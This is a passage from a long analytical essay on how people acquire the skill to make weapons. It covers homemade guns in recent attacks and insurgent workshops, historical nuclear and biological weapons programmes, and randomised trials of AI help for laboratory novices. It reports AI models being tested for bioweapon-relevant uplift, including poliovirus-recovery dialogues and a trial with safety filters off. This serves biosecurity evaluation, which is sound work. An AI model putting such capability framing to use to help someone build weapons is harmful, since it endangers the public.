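According to the Nara District Court's findings, as summarised in *不服無期徒刑判決？* (詹, 2026), Yamagami's original target was a senior church figure, but he did not know when that person would next visit Japan. In early July he chose Abe, whom he associated with the church. He travelled to Okayama on 7 July, found no opportunity, and learned on the way home that Abe would be in Nara the next day.

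Yamagami had only a few days between choosing Abe and killing him, so he had probably built the gun earlier, with the church in mind. A builder who is waiting for an opportunity has no deadline and can keep rebuilding a gun until it works. He also needed the gun to work for only a few seconds, a much easier requirement than a soldier's.

The court sentenced Yamagami to life in prison in January 2026. His lawyers filed their grounds of appeal on 1 October and were still preparing for the hearing in late November, according to *安倍晋三元首相銃撃事件の控訴戦略は？* (鈴木, 2026). They are contesting the sentence and stressing Abe's links to the church, so the appeal is unlikely to reveal much more about how Yamagami learned to make guns.

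Printing played a larger part in the killing of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the American health insurer UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan on 4 December 2024. Luigi Mangione told a federal court that he had made the gun using a 3D printer, according to Altoona Mirror's *Mangione pleads guilty to stalking in UnitedHealthcare CEO killing* (2026). The gun appears to have been built from a parts kit, in which case a factory had made the parts that take the most skill to make.

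Even so, it seems to have malfunctioned. Gigafact's *Can you make a plastic/polymer gun with a 3D printer?* (2026) says that surveillance video shows the gun jamming. The jam didn't prevent Thompson's death, and a video can't show whether the cause was the printed frame, a factory part, the ammunition or how Mangione had assembled the gun.

Mangione pleaded guilty on 14 August 2026 to two federal stalking charges, including one for interstate stalking resulting in death. He faces up to life in prison at his federal sentencing on 18 December. New York State is also prosecuting him for murder. Miller (2026), in *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month*, reports that his lawyers want a judge to dismiss the state case because they say it would punish him twice for the same act, and that he is due in state court on 10 December.

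In 2013, newspapers warned of assassinations with printed guns. This killing came more than eleven years later, in a country where factory-made pistols are easy to buy. Mangione may have wanted a gun without a serial number because it would be harder to trace. Some people may therefore have a reason to make a gun even where they can easily buy one.

### Workshops before 3D printing

Organised groups have made guns in much larger numbers than any lone attacker. During the Second World War, the Polish resistance produced its own submachine gun, the Błyskawica, in an underground workshop in Warsaw. Insurgents in South America, including the People's Revolutionary Army in Argentina, later made about 5,000 copies of the Swedish Carl Gustaf submachine gun.

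Palestinian workshops based the "Carlo" on the same Swedish gun. Two gunmen armed with Carlos killed four people in Tel Aviv in June 2016, so commentators who called Halle the first terrorist attack with homemade guns were wrong.

Chechen workshops made a submachine gun, named after the Chechen word for "wolf", for about $100 apiece. It was a basic weapon, but fighters could use it to ambush soldiers and police officers and take their factory-made guns.

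Most of these groups copied or adapted a gun that already worked. Copying avoids errors like those Jacob Duygu found in the rifle files he downloaded. If the workshop also has an original, its members can compare each new part with it, even if nobody can say exactly what makes a part good. The physicists who had visited a working laser had a similar advantage over those who had only the circuit diagram.

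A workshop can also divide the work. A lone maker has to become passable at every step, and one bad part can ruin the gun. A worker who makes the same part every day needs to learn only that part and gets far more practice at it. This helps most with somatic knowledge, which people acquire through repetition.

Newcomers to a gun workshop can learn from an experienced gunsmith working beside them, who can stop them when they press too hard with a tool. Apprenticeship passes on knowledge that nobody has written down and keeps it in the workshop after the best gunsmith leaves. Schaufelbühl and colleagues note that blacksmiths in Pakistan, the Philippines, China and West Africa have made guns for decades and that the guns have become more sophisticated. Accumulated know-how is a natural explanation, although better tools and wealthier customers could have had the same effect.

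Making many guns also exposes rare faults. Suppose one gun in 20 has a defect. Someone who makes three guns has a 14% chance of seeing it, while a workshop that makes 100 will almost certainly see it and can look for the cause.

However, organised groups may make better guns simply because they have more people to choose from. A movement with thousands of members probably includes a few trained machinists, while a lone attacker has to have those skills already. A successful workshop may have needed only a few experts and many helpers, so its success doesn't show that it turned novices into gunsmiths.

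### Myanmar

After the army seized power in Myanmar in February 2021, opponents formed local defence groups and began making guns. Space War's *With homemade rifles, Myanmar self-defence groups take fight to junta* (2021), a report from the AFP news agency, describes a workshop in Kayah state that June. An amateur gunsmith was about to fit a trigger guard, while another man sanded the stock and inspected the finished rifle. The rifles resembled First World War weapons and were not always good enough for combat.

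Some groups also adopted the FGC-9, which Duygu had released less than a year before the coup. Dass found at least 18 public reports of the gun in the conflict by 2023. Fighters first used it for training, and videos from May 2023 appear to show it in combat in the Sagaing region.

These reports don't show how many guns the groups made, since one report can cover a single gun or a whole shipment. In one case, the security forces caught people transporting 11 printed guns through a conflict zone. Dass judged from photographs that the guns were well made despite the conditions in which they were probably produced, but photographs can't show how often a gun jams.

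Using the guns for training first would have been a sensible way to find faults, because someone could examine a jammed gun and tell the workshop without being under fire. But the fighters may also have kept the FGC-9 for training because they didn't trust it.

Veillon (2026), in *From Filament to Firepower*, argues that 3D printing is changing how armed groups supply themselves. Resistance groups in Myanmar have set up workshops in jungle hideouts and city safe houses, and Veillon thinks they now treat gunmaking as a lasting capability. But Veillon acknowledges that printed guns are not yet common on the battlefield and have not replaced smuggled weapons on a large scale. Printed guns still have problems with sustained fire, harsh conditions and quality control. Veillon gives no production figures, so it is hard to tell whether the workshops have armed hundreds of fighters or many thousands.

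The pattern partly fits the view that people make guns when they can't get ordinary ones. Dass writes that printing is uncommon in regions such as the Middle East and South Asia, where people can buy smuggled guns relatively easily. But Pakistan, in South Asia, has craft gunsmiths. Where smuggled guns are cheap, people may have no reason to print their own but still have reason to make guns for sale.

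Myanmar also illustrates how a workshop can spread the time spent learning over many guns. In February 2023, Dass cited estimates that making a printed gun takes 16 to 20 hours, not counting adjustments and testing, but wrote that learning to do it takes months of trial and error. Suppose the learning takes 500 hours and each gun takes 20. A person who makes one gun spends 520 hours on it, while a workshop that makes 100 spends an average of 25 hours on each, if one person's learning is enough for everybody.

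### What lone and organised makers can learn

| | Lone maker | Organised workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of know-how | Manuals, strangers online and the maker's own mistakes | All of these, plus co-workers, earlier guns and the people who use them |
| Feedback | A few test shots, and sometimes the attack itself | Regular firing, and faulty guns that come back for repair |
| Cost of secrecy | Little testing and no help in person | One discovery can expose many people |
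| Loss of the most skilled person | The project ends | Others may be able to carry on |

Secrecy mainly deprives a lone maker of information. Balliet could not take his guns to a shooting range and ask why they jammed. He may have been more cautious than he needed to be. The police expert said that neighbours must have heard the test shots, but that people nowadays often ignore a bang. Still, a maker who expects every shot to bring the police will fire very few, even if nobody is paying attention.

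An organised group that controls territory can test its guns openly, but it has more to lose if somebody finds its workshop. Veillon warns that such a discovery can give the enemy intelligence about the whole network. A group in hiding may be worse off still, because many people could give it away and it has nowhere to test its guns.

The four-man neo-Nazi cell in Finland was in roughly that position. Its members had made four FGC-9s, a cruder homemade gun and a converted gas gun, and had extra tools for production. According to Dass, they tested the FGC-9 by shooting at mailboxes, and had also shot at an African family's mailbox to intimidate the family. The shooting gave them some feedback but also left victims and evidence.

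Jim Holmgren, the Swede who tried to make three semi-automatic guns, worked alone but got advice from an online community. This gave him some of the knowledge an organisation would have, without the community's members knowing his plans. They could answer his questions but could not share the work or fire the guns for him. When the police arrived, he had only parts for the three guns.

The comparison leaves out many failed workshops, because those that produced nothing useful mostly go unrecorded, while failed lone attackers often end up in court. Workshops also had more money, worked for longer and tended to choose different guns. They probably make better weapons on average, but nobody knows how much of the difference comes from shared know-how.

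### When an unreliable gun is good enough

A Chechen fighter in an ambush needed a gun that worked only until he could take a better one from the enemy, so a gun that failed a military test could still do everything its maker wanted. Veillon similarly writes that insurgents have historically managed with weapons that were just good enough.

A homemade weapon doesn't have to fire to be useful for taking hostages, since it mainly has to frighten people. In December 2022 Balliet, by then serving a life sentence, used another homemade weapon to take prison officers hostage during an escape attempt. Nordot's *Imprisoned German synagogue attacker convicted of hostage-taking in attempted jailbreak* reports that other guards overpowered him and freed the hostages unharmed.

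The Halle attack can count as a success or a failure. Balliet killed two people with his home-built guns, but the guns were unreliable and did not get him into the synagogue. Better guns might not have got him through the gates either, but he could well have killed more people outside with them. His first aim was to show that improvised weapons were viable, and he did badly at it. Basra reports that both Balliet and others on the far right regarded the attack as a failure.

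Basra notes that Balliet's manifesto and video still turned up on the computers of later plotters, including Holmgren and Dean Morrice, the Somerset man whose unfinished gun police found in 2020. They may have admired the attack or studied it to avoid Balliet's mistakes.

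## How far the gun evidence applies to biological and chemical weapons

Organised gun workshops probably made better weapons than lone makers partly because their members could learn from one another. Scholars of nuclear and biological weapons describe the same advantage on a far larger scale. They argue that a weapons programme needs people who have done similar work before, as well as plans and materials. Their opponents reply that a determined person can learn the work alone, and that AI now makes this easier.

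### Nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make the bomb, even with every document intact, and anyone who wanted one again would have to partly reinvent it.

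Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal, reviews the evidence for this view. The Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the original American project. American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 people with that level of skill.

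In 1952 the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California. Its designers had all the explicit knowledge from the first laboratory, Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed, and one didn't knock down the tower that held the device.

These cases are ambiguous. Livermore's designers were testing new materials and techniques, so the designs may have been at fault, as with the plastic barrels that burst in Lausanne. The Soviet Union had to create a whole nuclear industry, which takes years however much the scientists know. Pakistan is a better test, because in 1982 China reportedly gave it blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks this hardly sped up the programme, but his account of the transfer relies on news reports.

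Livermore later ran an experiment that points the other way. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. However, a bomb design is comparable to a gun file, and the physicists never had to build anything.

A failure caused by lack of material can also be mistaken for a lack of skill. In November 2001, Osama bin Laden claimed that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, a boast he made about nuclear material was almost certainly false, and the group had probably bought radioactive waste. Al-Qaeda therefore never got far enough to show whether it could have built a nuclear bomb.

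Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" and rarely stops a determined state. Shariati (2008) goes further in *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"*, a reply to Alisa Carrigan's Physics Today article *Learning to build the bomb*. Carrigan had argued that the spread of know-how matters as much as the spread of materials, and she mentioned a small practical detail that centrifuge builders had needed to learn. Shariati pointed out that publishing the detail had made it explicit. He also thought that motivated countries would eventually learn what they needed, so reducing their reasons for wanting a bomb would work better than restricting knowledge.

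A delay can still matter a great deal because it gives police more time to intervene. They caught Robert Adamski with two unfinished guns.

### Biological weapons programmes

*What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) credits Kathleen Vogel with identifying the importance of tacit knowledge for biological weapons. Her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* criticises American threat assessments for concentrating on materials and technology and neglecting the people who would have to use them. Adalja recalls one such assessment, by a US commission that in 2008 predicted an attack with a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one, by 2013. No mass-casualty biological attack followed, but that could be because few people tried.

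Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has collected much of the historical evidence. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet programmes. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes Vector, a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s. Its staff included leading virologists, but none had worked on weapons, and they needed about five years to learn how, even with weapons scientists from another institute training them. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough. She adds that skill with one microbe transfers poorly to another, so a group that switches microbes after failing largely starts again.

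A second Soviet example resembles the spread of the TEA laser. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, describes how a Russian institute sent an anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan for production. The factory received samples and extensive written protocols but took five years to make the weapon. It closed the gaps in its knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work there. Adapting the process to local equipment, staff and conditions took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

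Secrecy makes such learning harder. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* that covert programmes have more difficulty with it than open ones because they restrict who can talk to whom. The Halle attacker had the same problem when he could not take his jamming guns to a shooting range.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example of a terrorist group that failed. Olvera reports in *Tacit Knowledge* that it had an estimated $1 billion and employed doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop and harmed nobody, because the strain was harmless and the group made mistakes in preparing and spraying it. A reader who had worked with DNA commented on the essay that the cult was freakishly incompetent and that a more methodical group might do better. One group's failure can't settle whether that is true, and Aum did succeed with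 a chemical weapon in 1995, when it killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin.

Evidence from state programmes may also overstate the difficulty for terrorists. Armies want weapons that they can store, transport and rely on, while an attacker may accept something much cruder, as the Chechen gunmakers did. Most of the history also predates modern laboratory equipment and kits.

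The veterans initially understated how hard their work was, though they might have had a reason to exaggerate it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the process stage by stage, he thought of something else they would have to know at each stage, and he ended by admitting that it was not so simple. American veterans reacted the same way. Her questions may have led them, but we would also expect this reaction if experts no longer notice how much they know.

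### Terrorists who learn from manuals

Small terrorist groups have more in common with home gunmakers than state laboratories do. Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, distinguishes *techne*, the abstract technical knowledge found in manuals, from *mētis*, practical knowledge gained through experience. He argues that the internet spreads *techne* well but *mētis* badly, which he thinks may be one reason al-Qaeda and similar groups had made so little use of online training.

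After five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, Kenney wrote in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010) that well-educated people do not necessarily make good terrorists. The medical doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 lacked the bomb-making skills of the petty criminals who had attacked London's transport network two years earlier, killing 56 people, including themselves.

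This comparison is good evidence that a degree in one field doesn't provide practical skill in another. It is weaker evidence about manuals, because two plots can differ in many ways, including luck. Kenney was also writing about documents and websites, where a reader can't describe what went wrong and get an answer.

### The case that tacit knowledge is overrated

In July 2011, a year after Kenney's articles, the Norwegian far-right extremist Anders Breivik set off a bomb in Oslo that he had built alone from written sources. The RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) uses his case to argue that safety assessments should stop assuming that biological weapons require tacit knowledge.

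*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's essay on the paper, describes why Breivik's work impressed Brent and McKelvey. Breivik had no formal scientific training. He learned from the internet, obtained what he needed, carried out difficult chemistry and combined the results into a working device. He solved many unexpected problems and kept notes, partly as a record and partly as a guide for others. Brent and McKelvey consider this work clearly more complex than the laboratory techniques scientists use with animal viruses. If an untrained person could do it alone, they see little reason to assume that virus work needs a mentor.

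They next argue that tacit knowledge, by definition, stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. They therefore divide it into separate capabilities and look for "elements of success" that an AI system can describe, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures. They also review past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses, which they think show that text can convey such work.

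Finally, they held dialogues with three AI models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used the recovery of live poliovirus from synthetic DNA as their test case and judged the models' guidance accurate. They concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon, and called for tests that cover all the elements of success.

Brent and McKelvey also criticize existing tests for overlooking how much AI can help people who already have some skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly argues that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

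*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reaches a similar conclusion. It groups laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. It estimates that basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

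They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that the simplest forms of misuse don't require it. They also point out that many people already have the basic skills. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

The estimates come from seven people with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which is a good basis for an estimate but doesn't make it a measurement. Jacob Duygu also knew his subject, and his figure of eight days for a novice to make an FGC-9 was still a guess. Most of the graduates and students also learned with teachers nearby, which a secret attacker usually can't do.

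### How critics reply

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's Georgetown article answers this kind of argument without mentioning Brent and McKelvey. She objects that some analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as laboratory tips that somebody could write down. In her account, some tacit knowledge is personal and unconscious, and people pass it on without realising it by working side by side. Some belongs to a team, with no single member having all of it, and tends to disappear if the team breaks up. This team knowledge is close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge.

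How tacit knowledge is defined matters because each side can be right about a different kind. A detail such as a short wire or a warning about the wrong plastic is easy to write down, but the feel of a good fit or the habits of a team are much harder to record.

AI developers' tests mostly cover tacit knowledge that can be put into words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes multiple-choice questions about facts known mainly to people in the field, or to those who have tried a procedure themselves. All the models tested scored above 63%, the level of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Questions with written answers can test only what someone has put into words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accordingly says that AI can provide "some kinds" of tacit knowledge.

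Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that novices can't tell good AI advice from bad. This was a problem in a 2025 laboratory trial, where AI systems often gave wrong advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague, 2026) reports those errors, but also reports that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Wrong advice is faulty explicit knowledge, like the errors in the rifle files that Duygu downloaded, and a better model can correct it without the user gaining any skill.

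Her last objection is that most assessments consider only the first stage, making the agent. To become a weapon, the agent must also survive processing, production in larger amounts and release. These stages need different skills, and both the American and Soviet programmes had agents that failed partway. Brent and McKelvey's virus test covers only part of this sequence. Breivik's bomb covers a whole project from idea to attack, but the project was not biological.

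Breivik's case is still strong evidence against the view that people can learn difficult technical work only from someone who has done it, although none of the laser builders Collins interviewed had succeeded without such contact. The case doesn't show that tacit knowledge is unnecessary, because Breivik seems to have acquired it through practice and repeated troubleshooting. It also doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, because Brent and McKelvey chose a man who finished his bomb, and nobody has counted the people who followed similar sources and gave up.

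Nor do the dialogues show whether a reader could follow the guidance, and the expert reviews of extremists' gunmaking instructions had the same limit.

### Guns and biology compared

Whether home gunmaking is a useful comparison depends on how the work differs. In the table, "easier" means that the feature makes gunmaking easier than biological weapons work for a novice to learn alone.

| Feature | Gunmaking | Biological weapons work | Are guns the easier case? |
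|---|---|---|---|
| Legality of practice | Usually lawful in the United States, a crime in many other countries | Basic laboratory work is widely lawful; making a weapon is not | Easier in the United States, often harder elsewhere for basic practice |
| Helping community | Large, and helps with the weapon itself | Larger, but helps with ordinary biology | Easier for the whole task, harder for basic skills |
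| Feedback | Usually immediate and obvious | Often slow and ambiguous | Easier |
| Cost and danger of failure | A broken part, sometimes an injury | Lost weeks, and possible infection with a dangerous agent | Easier |
| Standard parts | Excellent where factory gun parts are legal | Good for ordinary laboratory work, poor for later stages | Harder at first in strict countries, easier overall |
| Testing one step alone | Possible for most steps | Possible early on, much harder later | Easier |

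The law gives gunmakers a clear advantage over people seeking biological or chemical weapons only in some countries. The Liberator's files were most popular in the United States, Spain, Brazil, Germany and Britain, and according to Walther, only the United States gives people a general right to make a gun for themselves. A German can study biology openly but commits a crime by making a gun without a permit. A German who studied biology could become very good at basic techniques without doing anything suspicious, although these are only part of what a weapon requires.

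The two communities also offer different kinds of help. *DIY biology*, an essay on amateur biologists, describes community laboratories that run hands-on workshops, so a motivated amateur can build skills outside a university. Newcomers there can learn from someone in the same room, which isn't possible on a gun forum. But gun forum members answer questions about the weapon itself. Jim Holmgren could ask how to fix an FGC-9 without seeming unusual, while someone who asked at a community laboratory how to make an agent more harmful would alarm the other members.

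The biggest difference is probably how quickly makers learn that something has gone wrong. A gunmaker notices a misfire at once. Olvera explains that stray microbes can multiply and take over a culture, and that an inexperienced person may not understand the failure for weeks, if ever. Aum Shinrikyo apparently didn't know its anthrax was harmless when the group sprayed it. Trained students learn to recognise ordinary contamination, so this difference is smaller for people with some laboratory experience.

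A gunmaker also risks less by failing. A bad print wastes some plastic and a few hours. Firing a doubtful gun is dangerous, but the Lausanne scientists avoided most of the danger by using a clamp and a string. A person who mishandles a dangerous microbe may fall ill without noticing the mistake. Practicing with harmless organisms avoids that risk, but the skill may not transfer fully to dangerous ones if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that each agent needs its own expertise.

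Access to standard parts is the factor that comes closest to making guns harder to build than biological weapons. Biologists can buy reliable equipment and supplies, while FGC-9 builders have to make metal parts by hand. But even with standard supplies, living material can behave differently from place to place, as workers at the factory in Kazakhstan found. The later stages of a weapon, where most of the skilled work would remain, also have no equivalent of a parts kit.

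Gunmakers can test their work one step at a time. They can check whether two parts fit before making a third, and they can fire the finished gun into a block of soap. Biologists can also check many laboratory steps separately, but the later stages are harder to test without drawing attention or endangering the tester, and an agent that passed an early test may fail afterwards.

Chemical weapons probably fall between guns and biological weapons on several of these features. Olvera notes that a trace of contamination usually matters little in chemistry, because chemicals don't multiply. Feedback can therefore be clearer, although accidents can be deadly. Aum killed people with sarin and failed with anthrax, which fits this ranking. Breivik also used chemistry to make his explosives, so his success is better evidence about chemical work than about work with viruses.

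### Mechanisms and success rates

Several ways of learning appear in the evidence on both guns and biology. Biologists once needed a technician with "golden hands" to make PCR, a method of copying DNA, work reliably. Dennis describes how manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine that any laboratory with trained staff can buy. Similarly, 3D printers replaced some of the skill needed to make guns.

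The Kazakh factory, the laser laboratories and the gun workshops all benefited from people who had already done the work. Shariati's centrifuge detail and the corrections in gun guides both show that writing something down helps people who will never meet an expert. Both kinds of help have worked with very different technologies, so they probably apply to biological and chemical work too.

The gun evidence also suggests where AI is likely to help. An AI system can supply a missing fact or suggest why an attempt failed, much as an experienced forum member does. It has more trouble teaching hand movements through text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology (2026)* reports that novices rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because they could watch someone do the work. That limit may not last. Olvera writes that AI systems can give live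 video feedback on laboratory work, and even the most sceptical experts she interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer.

Success rates don't transfer in the same way. Nobody knows the rate for home-built guns, and even an exact figure would depend on how quickly builders can see and correct their mistakes. One of the Lausanne models took about 20 tries to fire. At one try a day, that would take just under three weeks, but at three weeks a try it would take more than a year, and many people would give up or get caught first.

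Harder work also doesn't necessarily mean a lower rate for biological weapons, because the people who attempt them may be different. A hobbyist with no training can try to print a gun on a whim, while somebody who seriously attempts a biological weapon may already have a biology degree.

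## Trials of AI help for novices in the laboratory

Nobody knows what share of home gunmakers fail, but researchers running a laboratory trial of AI help know who started, what each person had to do and who gave up.

The largest such trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to learn a set of tasks. The tasks used low-risk materials but together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the trial in full.

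### How the Active Site trial worked

Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half of all participants came from a biological field. Many had learned some biology in class, so they may have done better than the general public would.

The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring out tiny amounts of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The main comparison counted participants as successful only if they completed cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The virus could not reproduce on its own.

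Staff gave participants safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, chose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items, and could try each task as often as they liked. They had 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in total, and were not allowed to study at home.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had already taken a four-hour course on using AI. The AI group could choose any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The companies' filters for dangerous questions were off. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week.

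Participants in both groups could watch videos and read old forum threads, but they could not post questions or contact anyone for help. The internet group was therefore like someone who has a gun file and its guide but can't send a photograph to experienced builders. If its members could have asked strangers for help, they might have succeeded more often, which would have made any advantage from AI look smaller.

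Participants knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who judged their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together. This blinding prevented the judges' hopes from influencing the results. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the change to favour one side.

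Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions, 13 from the AI group and 12 from the internet group. The main analysis counts them as failures. This barely distorts the comparison because the two groups lost almost the same number of people, but counting arrested gunmakers as failures would badly distort a success rate.

### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four (P = 0.759).

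Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead of the internet group, at 7.8%. The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting far more people to succeed, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The uplift ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have considerably lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

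The results for single tasks are more informative because more people completed them. The percentages in the table come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.75 |
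| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.76 |

The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group (P = 0.025). The researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so this result could be due to chance. But the AI group also finished about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts, which makes a real benefit more plausible.

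The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's summary puts the figure at 16 of 17, probably because it divides the tasks differently. Both figures are weaker evidence than they appear because the steps are not independent. Anybody who completes the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through to later steps. On milestones the researchers had set in advance, the AI group was ahead in three of these four tasks and level in virus production, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

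After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely, at least for these AI models and these novices.

### How participants used the models

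People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but this varied greatly, and a few hardly used the models. Forty per cent never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the cause.

Participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Those who were struggling may have asked more questions, so this doesn't show that the advice was useless.

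Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the tasks don't explain why the AI users were disappointed. The people without AI may have imagined a better assistant than the one the AI users had.

### Which kinds of knowledge AI supplied

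AI seems to have helped most with getting started. More people in the AI group began each task, and they tended to get further before they stopped. A beginner first has to find out which methods exist and what supplies to get. This missing knowledge is mostly what Collins calls relational, since an experienced biologist could explain much of it in a short conversation.

In molecular cloning, the AI group asked for supplies sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to ask for the correct ones, because the models often recommended the wrong supplies and produced incorrect DNA sequences. The problem at this stage was faulty explicit knowledge rather than a lack of manual skill.

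Cell culture, by contrast, was easier for novices than the researchers had expected. They had thought it would be hard because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells beside a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher. This fits the estimate by Jia and colleagues that basic laboratory techniques take weeks, not years, to learn without supervision. It also shows that a task's reputation for needing tacit knowledge can be a poor guide to whether beginners can learn it alone.

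Micropipetting was the trial's closest test of somatic knowledge alone. Half of the AI group had passed within about two days, and half of the internet group within about three. Participants with AI typically needed five attempts, compared with eight for the others. But the groups' final pass rates differed by only four percentage points. AI apparently made practice more efficient, perhaps by suggesting what to change after a bad result, and most people without it passed after more practice.

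The trial hardly tested collective knowledge. Participants worked alone, and staff had decided what counted as success and had bought and set up the equipment. Participants didn't have to learn whose advice to trust or how a team divides its tasks. They also didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project, which is where the Soviet factory in Kazakhstan needed help from people who had done the work before.

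### What forecasters had expected

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast for all three core tasks | Internet only | AI and internet |
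|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions. Like the veteran weapons scientists whom Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed, they may have forgotten how much they once had to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, so the gap between them and the other forecasters could partly be chance.

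Much of the virologists' error was about what novices could do without AI. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. So a person can badly misjudge how hard a task is and still have moderate expectations of how much AI would help.

After learning the results, most forecasters lowered their expectations for the AI group in future trials. The median prediction was that 7% of the group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Another trial with about 75 people in each group could easily fail to detect a rise to 11%.

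### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a much smaller trial with ten of its own employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use only the internet. The other five could also use ChatGPT, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and a version that took input from a camera and microphone. Everyone tried to complete a three-day procedure in which harmless bacteria make a protein, and those who failed could try again.

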